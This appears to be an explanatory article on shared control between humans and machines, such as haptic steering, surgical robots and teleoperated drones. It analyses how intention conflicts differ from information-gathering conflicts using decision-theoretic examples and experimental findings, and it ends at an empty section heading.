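# Intention conflicts and information-gathering conflicts between humans and autonomous systems in shared control

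## What is shared control, and what counts as a conflict in it?

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, and their inputs together determine what happens. For example, a driver holds a steering wheel while an electric motor turns it towards the middle of the lane. A surgeon moves a cutting tool that a robot arm also holds. Someone with severe paralysis directs a wheelchair through brain signals, while the wheelchair's sensors and software help choose its path. Engineers use shared control when a machine can handle much of a task but not everything that may come up, and a person working alone would be slower, less precise or quicker to tire.

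In shared control, a conflict arises when the human and the machine would take incompatible actions at the same moment, whatever the cause. Suppose a robot stops in front of a box because its software forbids all contact, while the operator means to push the box aside. This is an intention conflict. Both have detected the box, but their goals or constraints differ, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Suppose instead that the robot stops because its range sensor registers tall grass as a solid obstacle, while the operator can see on camera that it is grass. This is an information-gathering conflict because the two have sensed different things, and pooling their data would resolve it.

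### Sharing, trading and supervising

The vocabulary of shared control comes from research on remote-controlled robots. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and a machine reaches some of them on its own. In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control, in which human and computer are active at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns.

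Later authors used "shared control" so loosely that Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter definition in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*. Under this definition, a person and a robot share control when they interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a changing task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result.

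The word "congruently" excludes traded control, since a driver who hands the car to an autopilot for ten minutes is outside the loop during that time. The perception-action cycle excludes warning systems and decision aids. A beep at the lane marking helps the driver perceive, but the driver still does all the steering. The condition that either side could do the task alone excludes the stabilising computers of some military aircraft. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) points out that such an aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails, so pilot and computer work at the same time but on different tasks.

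The early literature treated shared and traded control as types of supervisory control. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) instead classes supervisory control as a special form of traded control, because the supervisor watches and thinks but does not act until taking over. This classification fits the 1978 distinction better, and it places most of what advertisers call self-driving under traded control.

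One vehicle can combine shared and traded control. In an example from de Winter and colleagues, a driver gets guiding forces on the steering wheel and also switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead. The driver shares control of the steering with the system and trades control of the speed. Automatic emergency braking also counts as traded control, although the driver does not hand over control, because the system activates itself and its input replaces the driver's instead of combining with it.

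One reason to share control with a machine that is good enough to steer is that trading control, where the driver and the machine take turns, causes delays. A driver who has only been supervising needs time to take over, and according to Flemisch and colleagues, most of that time goes into working out what is happening on the road rather than moving hands and feet. A driver who has kept hold of a wheel that the machine also turns is already involved in the driving. The benefit is disputed. De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that shared control yields only small gains over manual driving. Abbink replies that performance was never the main aim, and that shared control should keep people engaged so that they catch the machine's errors when it reaches its limits. After ten years of classroom debates, de Winter and colleagues reached a compromise: sharing is better in moderately complex surroundings,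 and trading is better in simple ones. They concede that only a few experiments have compared the two directly. If Abbink is right, the main reason to have shared control is that it lets the person disagree with the machine.

### Mixing inputs and sharing forces

Shared control mostly takes two technical forms. In one, called input mixing, a computer combines the person's command and the machine's command into one, for example by taking a weighted average. Engineers use the term arbitration for the rule or process that turns the two inputs into one action. Some experimental systems for heart surgery mix inputs. The robot moves its instruments along with the beating heart, so the surgeon can operate on a still image and never feels the correction. Brain-controlled wheelchairs also have to mix inputs, because their users often have no limb they can push with.

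Haptic shared control works through forces that the person can feel. Human and machine both push on one wheel, stick or pedal, and only the resulting position of that wheel, stick or pedal goes on to the vehicle. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a steering system by Griffiths and Gillespie that shows the principle. Software calculates which wheel angle would keep the car in its lane, and a motor behaves like a spring that ties the wheel to that angle. In its simplest form the spring follows one equation:

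torque = K × (recommended angle − actual angle)

K is the stiffness of the spring. The driver steers alone when K is zero, and the software determines the wheel's position regardless of what the driver does when K is very large. Between these extremes, K sets the machine's authority, meaning how far its input prevails over the driver's when they conflict. A stiffer spring holds the car closer to the recommended line but is harder to overpower. Griffiths and Gillespie's drivers followed their lane at least 30 per cent better with the system than without it, and visual demand fell by about 29 per cent. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found that none of the user studies with a fixed stiffness explained how the designers had chosen it; most seem to have tuned it by trial and error.

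The spring can also push away from a boundary instead of pulling towards a line, as when a surgical robot resists any movement into tissue that the surgeon must not cut. The choice affects how often conflicts occur. A system that guides towards one best path produces a force whenever the person leaves it, even harmlessly, while a system that guards a boundary produces no force until the person comes near it.

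People can relax and ignore these forces, stiffen their muscles against them, or give way and so amplify them. As long as designers keep the forces below what a human arm can produce, the person can always overpower them. Abbink and colleagues object that input mixing, by contrast, gives the machine final control over steering and hides what the machine is doing, so a driver who wants to overrule it may not know when or how hard to steer against it.

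### Carrying a table

Flemisch and colleagues explain the structure of joint work with the example of two people carrying a small table across a room. Each influences the table's movement, and they share the load and the control. If a simple wagon replaces one of them, it assists but controls nothing. If the wagon has sensors and software that steer the table clear of obstacles, the person and the machine share control. A third person who stands by and calls out "turn around" or "you first" also affects where the table goes, without touching it.

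The scene has three layers. The operational layer is the carriers' lifting, pushing and turning from one second to the next. The tactical layer is the next manoeuvre, such as which way round to take the table through a door, and this is where the bystander has influence. The strategic layer is the plan, agreed beforehand, to bring the table to a bus and drive to a concert in another city. Flemisch and colleagues add a cooperational layer across all three, for communication about the cooperation itself. They use "shared control" mainly for the operational layer, where actions have their immediate effect, though they allow that people and machines can also share tactics and strategy.

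Shares of control can differ from layer to layer and change over time. In H-Mode, a driving concept that takes its name and idea from horse riding, the driver can hold a "tight rein", with about 80 per cent of the control, or a "loose rein", with about 20 per cent. A third setting, "secured rein", gives the machine full control.

Each partner's behaviour also has three stages: perception, cognition and response. Shared control requires only that human and machine respond together. They often perceive together too, but their cognition is not directly connected, so each can predict the other's next action only by observing its behaviour. Human and machine can therefore steer the same car based on different understandings of the road, without either detecting the difference.

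### Rules for design, and the state of the testing

Abbink and colleagues condensed the advice of the field into three axioms:

- Communication: shared control should join the efforts of human and robot so that each directly perceives how the other is shaping its intent, without having to wait for the vehicle's movement to reveal it. A corollary tells designers to minimise conflicts by modelling the robot's actions on human behaviour and, where conflict occurs all the same, to leave the human the time and ability to influence what the robot does.
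- Use: shared control adds most to safety where conditions can change quickly beyond what the robot's designers foresaw, and most to performance where human skill or perception is the bottleneck. The corollary asks designers to make the system's limits explicit to its users.
- Evaluation: researchers should test a system beyond the task and the limits for which its makers designed it, as well as within them.

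In their rule on evaluation, Abbink and colleagues admit that they, like other groups, had mostly tested their systems on the tasks they had built them for, a practice they call "rather self-confirming". Human and machine are unlikely to disagree seriously in such tests, because the designers have already removed the situations in which the machine would be wrong.

Shared control has been studied widely. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, searched three general robotics venues for the years 2020 to 2024 and found 405 papers that used the term "shared control" or the near-synonym "shared autonomy". It kept the 195 that built or studied such a system. Robots that assist disabled people were the most common application, with 49 papers, followed by general handling of objects with 46 and medicine with 35. Forty-four papers used haptic devices for input.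 The survey applies the terms broadly and counts a dozen papers on traded control, but the true volume of work is certainly larger, because it leaves out specialised journals. Road driving, which accounts for much of the research on haptic steering, also has no heading of its own among the survey's ten application areas.

The experiments are small. In 41 of the 195 papers, there were fewer than two participants, which usually means that the researchers ran no user study or tested the system themselves. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10, and most experiments lasted less than an hour. Researchers can show that a controller works with ten people, and some of these samples consisted of surgeons or other experts who are hard to recruit. But they can learn little from such small, short experiments about rare disagreements, or about how users behave after spending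 months learning when the machine tends to be wrong.

### Why a conflict is not always a fault

On a steering wheel, a conflict appears as the driver and the motor applying torque in opposite directions. Many such conflicts are trivial because drivers use the room within a lane differently. For example, a driver may cut a bend slightly while the motor pulls towards the centre, which harms nobody. The opposing torques belong to the operational layer, but the conflict may originate in a higher layer, as when the driver has begun to change lanes and the software is still following the old one.

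When the human is right, the machine's resistance is at best a nuisance and can be dangerous. Abbink and colleagues note that people get annoyed when they have to work against forces contrary to their intentions. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 drivers in a simulator overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. In every automated run, the software failed without warning to detect one motorcyclist and steered a course that would have hit him unless the driver intervened. In half of these runs, the driver and a motor both applied force to the steering wheel, so the driver had to steer against the motor. In the other half, control was traded. The motor gave up all authority as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, a light touch, and began to take it back only after the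 driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

The stronger the conflict between the torques, the less the drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions. They also commented that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, whereas light guidance in the direction they already meant to go improved it. This correlation does not prove that the torque caused the feeling, and the participants were all young adults connected to one university. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measurement, not as general findings about drivers.

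Surgery supplies the opposite case. With the RIO, a robot arm for joint operations, the surgeon guides the cutter by hand, and the arm resists only when the tool begins to leave the area marked in the surgical plan. If the surgeon's hand has slipped, this resistance is the help the arm is meant to give, and an arm that yielded to every firm push could not provide it. Researchers have tried a similar barrier in eye surgery, where software uses the microscope image to set a boundary that stops the instrument from going too deep into a membrane of the retina.

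The advice to minimise conflict must therefore have exceptions, and Abbink and colleagues do not follow it throughout. They write that users of brain-controlled wheelchairs prefer to have authority over the device, but that safety should take precedence, and that users should be able to override the assistance when the situation is not safety-critical. This leaves open who decides whether a situation is safety-critical. The wheelchair's software will classify it using its own sensor data and constraints, which the user may be disputing.

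In the spring equation, the torque depends on K and on the gap between the two angles, but not on whether the driver or the system is right. A K high enough to hold the car in its lane when a drowsy driver drifts will also oppose an alert driver who swerves around a motorcyclist the sensors have missed. Stiffness alone therefore cannot determine whether the motor should yield. A designer also has to know why the angles differ, since the same gap can arise because the driver and the system have different aims or because they have sensed different things.

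## How does an intention conflict differ from an information-gathering conflict?

A driver and a steering motor can disagree for reasons other than intention and information gathering. In *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016) observed that earlier research had identified several types and causes of conflict but offered no coherent framework for relating them. They proposed five possible sources: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. Their framework was inspired by hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into subtasks and those into smaller steps, and they discuss examples from driving, remote-controlled robots and surgery. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) repeat the list as an account of where conflicts in shared control come from in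 *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, which Flemisch co-wrote.

An invented scene can illustrate all five. A driver shares the steering with software that turns the wheel through a motor, and the car is approaching a van parked half in its lane. If the driver means to stop behind the van to deliver a parcel but the software is set to pass it, they differ in intent. If the driver notices feet under the van but the car's sensors do not detect them, they differ in the information they gather. If the driver and the camera both register the van's flashing indicator, but the driver concludes that the van is about to pull out and the software classifies it as stationary, they differ in processing. If they agree that the van will pull out, they may still differ in their decisions, the driver choosing to wait and the software to get past quickly. Finally, both may choose to steer left, but the motor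 begins to turn the wheel before the driver does, so for half a second they push against each other while carrying out the same decision.

The right response to a conflict depends on its source. In *Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework*, Izadi, Ghasemi and Karimi Shahri (2020) used a different scheme with four types of conflict between driver and automation. They concluded that the automation should adjust its impedance, which is roughly how firmly it resists the driver's hands, differently for each type.

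Itoh and colleagues also call conflicts undesirable when the human is right and desirable when the machine is. This distinction works well for a dispute over whether the shape in the rover's path is grass, because that question has a factual answer. It is harder to apply to a difference in intent. If an operator wants to push a box aside and the software forbids contact, both may have the facts correct, and nobody can call either one right without first deciding whose aim should count.

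### A test for telling them apart

The definitions and numbers that follow are a construction from standard decision theory, not a formulation by Itoh and colleagues. Decision theory describes a choice with three ingredients. An agent *i*, here the human or the machine, can take various actions *a*, and the world may be in various states *s*. The utility U_i(a, s) is a number for how good action *a* would be in state *s*, given that agent's goals and constraints. The agent's observations o_i give each state a probability P(s | o_i). The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

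choice of i = the action a with the largest sum, over all states s, of P(s | o_i) × U_i(a, s)

A human and a machine are in conflict when their choices are incompatible. If their choices would become compatible once each had both sets of observations, with their utilities unchanged, the conflict is an information-gathering conflict. If their choices would still be incompatible because their utilities differ, it is an intention conflict. Utilities can differ without causing a conflict, as long as both sides choose the same action.

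Take a rover, a small wheeled robot that an operator drives from a distance, with software that can brake. A tall shape stands in its path. Driving through grass is worth +10 because it saves time, hitting something solid costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. Operator and software share these values. If *p* is the probability that the shape is solid, then the expected utility of driving on is

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

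The expected utility of driving on is positive only when *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The rover's range sensor measures distance from reflections, and tall grass reflects much as a wall does. From this reading, the software estimates a 70 per cent chance of "solid". Driving on then has an expected utility of −67, so the software brakes. The operator sees grass on the camera and estimates a 2 per cent chance of "solid", which gives driving on an expected utility of +7.8.

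Pooling the two sets of data requires an assumption about how they are related. If grass and solid objects were equally likely before anyone looked, and the sensor and the operator's view of the camera image err independently, the odds multiply under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The range sensor's 70 per cent gives odds of 7 to 3 that the shape is solid, and the operator's 2 per cent gives odds of 1 to 49. Their product is 1 to 21, a probability of about 4.5 per cent. Driving on is now worth +5 to both of them, so they no longer conflict.

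Pooling does not always favour the human. If the operator had been a little less sure and had put the chance of "solid" at 5 per cent, the operator would still have valued driving on at +4.5. But the pooled probability would have been about 11 per cent, which is above the break-even point, so both would have chosen to stop. Pooling data also differs from averaging the two estimates. The average of 70 and 2 per cent is 36 per cent, so a rover that used the average would stop in front of the grass.

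With an empty cardboard box in place of the grass, both the operator and the software identify the object correctly. The operator wants to push it aside and values this at +10. The software forbids all contact, so it rates touching anything as worse than stopping. Sharing their observations would not resolve the disagreement, because neither has observed anything that would surprise the other.

The formula also helps to place the other sources of conflict. Intent corresponds to the utilities, and information gathering to the observations. Information processing is the step from observations to probabilities, and decision-making is the step that selects an action. Action implementation lies outside the formula, between the chosen action and the movement of the hand or motor. Pooling equalises only the observations, so a conflict that remains afterwards may come from intent, processing, decision-making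 or implementation. To confirm that the cause is intent, one has to rerun the calculation with the same utilities on both sides and see whether the disagreement disappears.

### When both causes are present

Suppose the rover's designers had been more cautious than its operator and had set the cost of hitting something solid at 1,000 instead of 100. The software's expected utility of driving on then depends on its data and on this setting:

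| Cost of hitting something solid | With the software's own data (70% solid) | With pooled data (4.5% solid) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as for the operator | −67, stop | +5, drive on |
| 1,000 | −697, stop | −36, stop |

The rover drives on only if both the data and the cost change. An engineer who only gives the software access to the camera will see no improvement and may conclude that the data were never the problem. Lowering the cost to 100 without adding the camera will not help either. This is an intention conflict by the definitions above, because it would remain if both sides had the same information, but changing the utilities alone would not resolve it. In the extreme case of an absolute ban on any risk of touching something solid, the software would stop for the grass as well, unless it could be certain that nothing solid was there.

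Both causes also appeared in an experiment where a person and software actually divided control. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), an operator and the software could each change how autonomously a mobile robot drove. At times they competed for control, which the paper attributes to a mismatch in what the two treated as ideal performance. The operator might be trying to explore more effectively or get around an unforeseen obstacle, while the software optimised a different route between known waypoints without information about the context. The paper distinguishes this from shared control, where the operator cannot take over by switching the robot's level of autonomy, but the causes of conflict can be the same in both. An operator who wants to explore has a different aim from software designed to find the best route between waypoints. An operator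 who steers around an unforeseen obstacle may have the same aim as the software and differ from it only in having noticed the obstacle.

The two cases look alike from the outside because the operator leaves the planned route in both. They also look alike if goals are described in too much detail. A driver who swerves to avoid a pothole briefly has a different goal from software that is keeping to the middle of the lane. But the driver has this goal only because they saw the pothole, and the software might have swerved too if it had detected it. The utilities in the test should therefore refer to outcomes, such as arriving safely, and not to intermediate goals that depend on what someone has observed. Varga and colleagues describe a similar layering of goals in a factory, where a worker and an automated system share the aim of running a machine safely and efficiently but may have smaller disagreements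 about how to do so.

### The same goal and the same data

When a driver cuts a bend slightly and the steering motor pulls back towards the centre of the lane, both may have all the relevant data and the same goal of getting round safely. They conflict over procedure, in this case the line to take through the bend. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) notes that people and machines can interfere with each other over shared resources and procedures as well as over goals.

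Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, investigated whether such conflicts arise because drivers differ from one another. Many steering systems use the same simplified model of lane keeping for everyone, a look-ahead controller that bases its guidance on a point some distance in front of the car. Experiments had found that such guidance improves performance and reduces steering activity but increases steering torques. Boink and colleagues suspected that the extra torque came from many small conflicts between individual drivers and the constant model, so they tuned the controller's parameters to each driver.

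The individual settings matched the steering wheel angles that drivers wanted more closely, but they did not reduce torque by a relevant amount, because discrepancies in timing and in the car's sideways position remained. A driver and the system can evidently agree on how far to turn the wheel and still conflict over when to turn it. The timing problem seems to come more from decision-making or action implementation than from intent, although the experiment was not designed to separate these sources. Boink and colleagues recommended more realistic models of how drivers steer.

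De Jonge (2012) had encountered a similar limit two years earlier in a master's thesis at Delft, *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*. Twelve current and former students guided a dot around a course with sharp corners and narrow passages, as if moving a nuclear rod through a power plant. A motorised handle gently pulled them towards a recommended path, which was either the centreline of the course or the average path the same person had taken earlier without support. De Jonge also tested a version in which the path shifted from round to round towards where the person was actually moving.

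Copying a person's own path did not reduce the support forces compared with using the centreline, but it did reduce the number of small steering corrections when the path stayed fixed. Letting the path adapt reduced the forces whichever path the person had started with. Neither change affected completion times or errors. De Jonge had proposed the adaptation because support lets people move faster, and people prefer a different path at a higher speed. If so, a designer cannot simply record someone's preferred path and build it into the machine, because the preference changes once the machine starts to help. In *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, the journal version of this work, De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues describe momentary increases in force, discomfort and even reduced performance as possible results when the person's and the machine's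 desired paths differ.

De Jonge also limited the adaptation by keeping the recommended path at least 2.5 millimetres from the walls, so that the system would not support dangerous movements. A participant who wanted to cut a corner more tightly would have met resistance in every round, however often they repeated the movement.

Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, had more success with a different design. Sixteen people drove through ten bends in a simulator at 24 metres per second (about 86 kilometres per hour), using two controllers. The older one predicted how far the car would deviate from the road's centreline a short time ahead and corrected for it. The new one followed a path fitted to the participants' average driving and added a feed-forward torque, a push into the bend that does not depend on the car deviating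 first. With the new controller, conflicts fell by a factor of 2.3 and the torque that drivers had to apply fell by a factor of 3.2. Scholtens and colleagues credit both the more human path and the feed-forward torque. But the controllers differed in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a closer match between preferred paths from the effect of better timing. Participants' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the controllers.

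Scholtens and colleagues count a conflict whenever the driver's torque and the controller's torque have opposite signs, and they take this to indicate "opposing intentions". This use of "intentions" is broader than the one defined here. If a faulty sensor misplaced the lane marking by 20 centimetres, the torques would also oppose each other, even though driver and software shared the goal of staying in the lane. The measure detects a conflict but does not identify its source.

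A difference over the line through a bend can belong to several classes. If the driver values a smooth ride and the software is designed to prioritise the centre of the lane, their utilities differ. This is a mild intention conflict that more data will not resolve. If the same line would be acceptable to both but they begin to turn at different moments, the difference may lie in implementation. If both have the same view of the road but one misjudges how sharp the bend is, the difference lies in information processing.

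The pooling test assumes that both sides process the same data in the same way. Suppose that the rover's software also has access to the camera, but its image classifier labels the grass as a fence. The two sides then disagree even though they have the same data and want the same outcome. Two agents are bound to reach the same probabilities from the same data only if they start from the same assumptions about what is likely and how their sensors behave. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021), which discusses physically coupled systems, attributes conflicts to incompatible goals, but adds that a high-performing system may also need some alignment between the internal models or expectations of human and machine.

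### Observation, interpretation and action

Wen (2023) classifies conflicts differently in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*. Wen writes about process industries, where an operator and an automatic controller act on the same plant, and uses "AI" for any automated system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Wen defines a human-AI conflict as a difference in how the two observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. Such a conflict can develop in three ways. Typically, a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation, which leads to a difference in action. The two can also observe the same thing but interpret it differently, and so act differently. Finally, a conflict of action can arise directly if one of them provokes it.

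Wen defines an observation conflict with a simple equation. The machine's reading is the normal value plus any sensor fault and any effect of a cyberattack. The human's reading is the normal value plus any human error and any effect of sabotage. The normal value cancels out when one subtracts the human's reading from the machine's:

observation difference = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

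Suppose a chemical tank is 60 per cent full, but the sensor its controller relies on is stuck at 40 per cent. An operator who reads a separate gauge correctly will disagree with the controller by 20 percentage points. If the operator misreads the gauge as 40 per cent, there is no conflict, but both are wrong. The lack of a conflict is therefore no evidence that either side has the facts right.

Wen compares interpretations by the categories to which the human and the machine assign what they observe, and actions by the commands they give. Wen concedes that human interpretation is difficult to measure, because nobody can directly observe how a person reaches a conclusion. Every difference also affects what both sides observe at the next moment. If an operator opens a valve while the controller is closing it, both will then observe a flow that matches neither one's goal.

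This scheme only partly matches the five sources. The rover's range sensor and the operator may both detect a shape two metres ahead. There is then no observation conflict about its distance, so a dispute over whether it is solid would count as an interpretation conflict, even though the operator's camera image would settle it. Wen's interpretation conflicts can thus include cases where one side lacks data and cases where both have the data but draw different conclusions. These cases need different remedies, since a missing camera image can be shared, while a poor classifier has to be improved.

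The cardboard box presents a larger problem because both sides observe it and identify it correctly, so only their actions conflict. The equation has no term for goals. Wen's common causes of conflict are sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage, all of which involve something going wrong. But an operator who pushes an empty box aside need not be making an error or committing sabotage, and the software that stops the rover is working as designed. An investigator who looked only for Wen's four causes would be likely to blame the operator or the software, and more easily the operator.

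The pooling test, however, is vulnerable to one of the attacks Wen lists, false data injection, in which an intruder feeds invented readings into the system. Pooling works only if each side's observations are weighted by how reliable they are. If an attacker had falsified the range readings, combining them with the operator's camera image would make the joint estimate worse than the operator's own, and the two sides might then agree on the wrong action.

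### What a machine can intend

In the definitions above, which give the machine a utility function, the machine's intention is only the set of objectives and constraints by which its software selects actions. In the mathematical model of Varga and colleagues, it consists of a target position and numerical weights that determine how strongly the software penalises distance from the target and effort. The term implies nothing about desires or experiences, so it can apply to a rover or a steering motor even if, as Wen writes, AI at present "has no value judgment".

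The operator's conflict is often with the designer rather than the machine, but software can also act in ways its designer would not want. The person who wrote the rule against contact presumably wanted to prevent damage, and might be happy for the rover to push an empty box. In that case the operator and designer agree, and only the code prevents the rover from pushing it. In another building the designer may have meant the rule literally, for example because the rover must not carry contamination between objects. The rover would stop in front of the box in both buildings, and an operator could not tell from its behaviour which reason applied.

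Whether a rule accurately expresses its designer's wishes makes little difference to the operator during a conflict, who faces the same resistance either way, but it matters afterwards. If the rule does not express those wishes, it needs correcting, and the designer should welcome the correction. If it does, better programming will not help, and the operator and designer, or their organisations, have to settle which aim takes priority.

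### When the machine does not know what the user wants

The distinction is also open to the objection that a conflict over intention can arise because the machine lacks information. Many assistive robots have no fixed aim beyond helping the user, so they have to estimate what the user is trying to do. *Shared Control in Robot Teleoperation With Improved Potential Fields* explains that a user may have several goals in mind, and that the robot may not know them beforehand and should infer them from the user's actions. Because this inference is uncertain, the robot should assist movement towards all the likely goals instead of committing to one. The 2019 mobile robot study likewise lists a wrong inference about the operator's intention as one reason its software overrode operators incorrectly.

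The pooling test can handle this if the user's goal counts as one of the unknown facts. For example, a robot arm sits between a cup and a bowl. The user wants the bowl, but the software estimates from the first joystick movements a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the cup, and it starts to move the arm there. If the software aims only to fetch whatever the user wants, it will change direction as soon as it learns that the user wants the bowl. The conflict ends when the user shares a fact, so it behaves like an information-gathering conflict, even though the fact concerns a goal and the user didn't need a sensor to discover it. Assistance games are the extreme case. They are mathematical models in which the machine's only purpose is to serve human preferences that it does not fully know.

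If the bowl contains hot soup and the arm's software forbids it to touch anything hot, telling the software which object the user wants will not move the arm. The software may have been uncertain about the goal before, but the rule against touching hot objects is what keeps the conflict going. Classifying a dispute about goals therefore requires asking what the machine would do if it had certain information about the user's goal. The problem was a lack of information if the machine would then adopt the goal, but the conflict is one of intention if the machine would still resist because of a constraint or an objective of its own.

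Varga and colleagues simulated almost exactly this case. They contrast their setting, which they call "conflict-by-design", with earlier work on conflicts that result from uncertainty. A human and an automated controller jointly steer a point on a plane, and a computer weights their commands equally. The human's target and the controller's target lie side by side, 0.6 units apart. The simulation gives the controller the human's target, so the controller does not have to guess it. The human is also a mathematical model, so the results illustrate the logic of the conflict but do not show how people behave.

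When the controller kept its own target, the conflict persisted. The strengths that Varga and colleagues gave to the two sides imply that the point comes to rest about 0.25 units from the human's target, where the opposing commands cancel out and neither side reaches its target. In a second version, the controller's target moved towards the human's by 1 to 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each time step, with 40 steps per second. The two targets converged, and the opposing commands faded away. The controller had known the human's goal from the start and received no new information about it, so the conflict ended because the controller's own goal changed.

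## When does a collision-avoidance system work against its operator's purpose?

Software cannot directly measure whether a remote-controlled aircraft or robot is safe, so designers write a rule based on what it can measure, such as the distance to the nearest object and the speed of approach. This rule suits an operator who only wants to get from one place to another, but it works against one whose task requires getting close to objects, such as inspecting a crack in a wall, flying through a narrow gap or pushing a box aside. The operator and the software can conflict even when their estimates of the wall's position match, because the rule penalizes closeness and has no term for what the operator gains from it.

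### How a force field pushes back

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied such a rule in detail. Their operators fly a simulated helicopter from the ground, using a camera image, a map display and a side-stick. The software surrounds the aircraft with an artificial force field, a zone that triggers a push on the stick when an obstacle enters it. The push helps most where the camera does not point, for example when the aircraft flies backwards.

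Smisek (2017), in *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, sets out the calculation. The software first works out how far the field should reach, from the aircraft's speed v and its maximum deceleration a, which is 1 metre per second squared:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

look-ahead distance = v × 2 seconds

The inner zone reaches 1.5 metres from the aircraft's centre, which is the radius of its rotor, plus the stopping distance. The outer zone adds another 1.5 metres plus the look-ahead distance. For an obstacle straight ahead, these parameters give the following distances, measured from the aircraft's centre:

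| Speed | The push starts at | The push is strongest from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 5.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 11.1 m | 4.6 m |
| 5 m/s (top speed) | 25.5 m | 14.0 m |

Next, the software gives the obstacle a risk value. The risk is 1 in the inner zone and 0 beyond the outer zone. In between it follows a smooth curve, so that the push does not start with a jolt:

risk = 1 + cos(π/2 + π/2 × d/d₀)

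Here d is the obstacle's distance from the edge of the inner zone, and d₀ is the width of the outer zone along the same line. The push points from the obstacle to the aircraft. A risk of 1 corresponds to moving the stick all the way in that direction, and a smaller risk to moving it part of the way.

Finally, the software converts the desired stick position into a turning force, or moment:

moment = (stiffness of the stick + stiffness of the arm) × desired deflection

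The equation includes the arm because a stiff arm moves less than a relaxed one under the same push. Smisek measured the arms of ten people and set the force so that it would move a relaxed arm to the desired position. An operator who agrees with the system can therefore relax, while one who disagrees has to stiffen the arm. If the operator lets go of the stick, the aircraft steers away from nearby obstacles.

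This default is a problem for an inspection. When the aircraft hovers with its rotor tips half a metre from a wall and its centre 2 metres away, the risk is 0.5, and the motor applies a force meant to pull the stick back by 11 degrees, half its range. Even with the lowest arm stiffness Smisek measured in this direction, the operator has to resist with about 7.5 newtons at the hand, roughly the weight of a 750-gram bag. The operator has to keep this up for the whole inspection, because the aircraft backs away if the arm relaxes.

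The operator meets the most resistance while approaching the place that needs inspecting. When the aircraft's centre is 2.5 metres from the wall, the risk is only 0.13 if it hovers but 0.78 if it moves towards the wall at 1 metre per second.

A force field can also hold an aircraft back from a gap that it would fit through. As the aircraft approaches, each edge of the gap pushes it back and to one side. The sideways pushes cancel out, but the backward pushes add up. Lam, Delannoy and colleagues (2005) note in *Effects of Haptic Feedback in the Tele-Operation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* that force fields were already known to give autonomous robots trouble between closely spaced obstacles and to make them oscillate. They expected the same problems to appear in the motion of the stick with a human operator.

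The gap is a less clear case of conflicting intentions than the wall. The operator and designer both want the aircraft to pass through the gap undamaged, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that the aircraft fits. At the wall, the formula keeps the aircraft away, as it was written to do.

### What the flight experiments found

Lam and colleagues tested force feedback with operators who steered an aircraft through an area full of obstacles. They concluded that the feedback was very useful for avoiding collisions, especially when visual information was insufficient. The aircraft's minimum distance from obstacles increased, and it spent less time within a critical distance of them. They count both results as gains in safety, which is reasonable if the operator only has to get past the obstacles. In an inspection, the same results could mean that the operator failed to get close enough.

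Sunil (2014) reports in *Tuning of a Haptic Collision Avoidance System for UAV Teleoperation* that force feedback significantly reduced the number of collisions in a later experiment by Lam, Mulder and van Paassen (2007). However, operators rated their workload higher with the feedback, mainly because of physical effort and frustration. Smisek attributes such results partly to how designers choose the strength of the force. They typically increase it until the number of collisions is low enough, which also shifts authority towards the machine.

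Smisek tested this explanation with twelve male graduate students in a flight simulator. Each flew with four settings: no force feedback, feedback matched to a relaxed arm, and feedback at half and twice that strength. They made four measured flights per setting, each past six buildings of different shapes. One building was U-shaped, and they had to fly into it backwards without seeing where they were going. They were told to put avoiding collisions first, flying through the centres of smoke plumes that served as waypoints second, and speed third. Every collision led to a 20-second pause.

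The number of collisions fell as the force increased, but collisions were rare and the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The matched setting reduced workload and improved operators' awareness of the situation compared with settings that ignored the properties of the arm. The double-strength setting had the fewest collisions, but operators liked it least and accepted it less than flying without any force feedback. They may well switch such a system off if they can.

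The force did not measurably affect how fast the students flew or how close they came to the waypoints. Smisek had expected this, since the feedback should ideally prevent collisions without interfering with the task. The experiment gives no evidence that the field kept operators away from their targets, but it was a weak test of this, because the plumes were points to fly through rather than surfaces to approach, and the instructions ranked avoiding collisions above everything else. The low acceptance of the double-strength setting shows that people dislike excessive force even when their main goal matches the system's purpose.

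### Goal conflicts and wrong models

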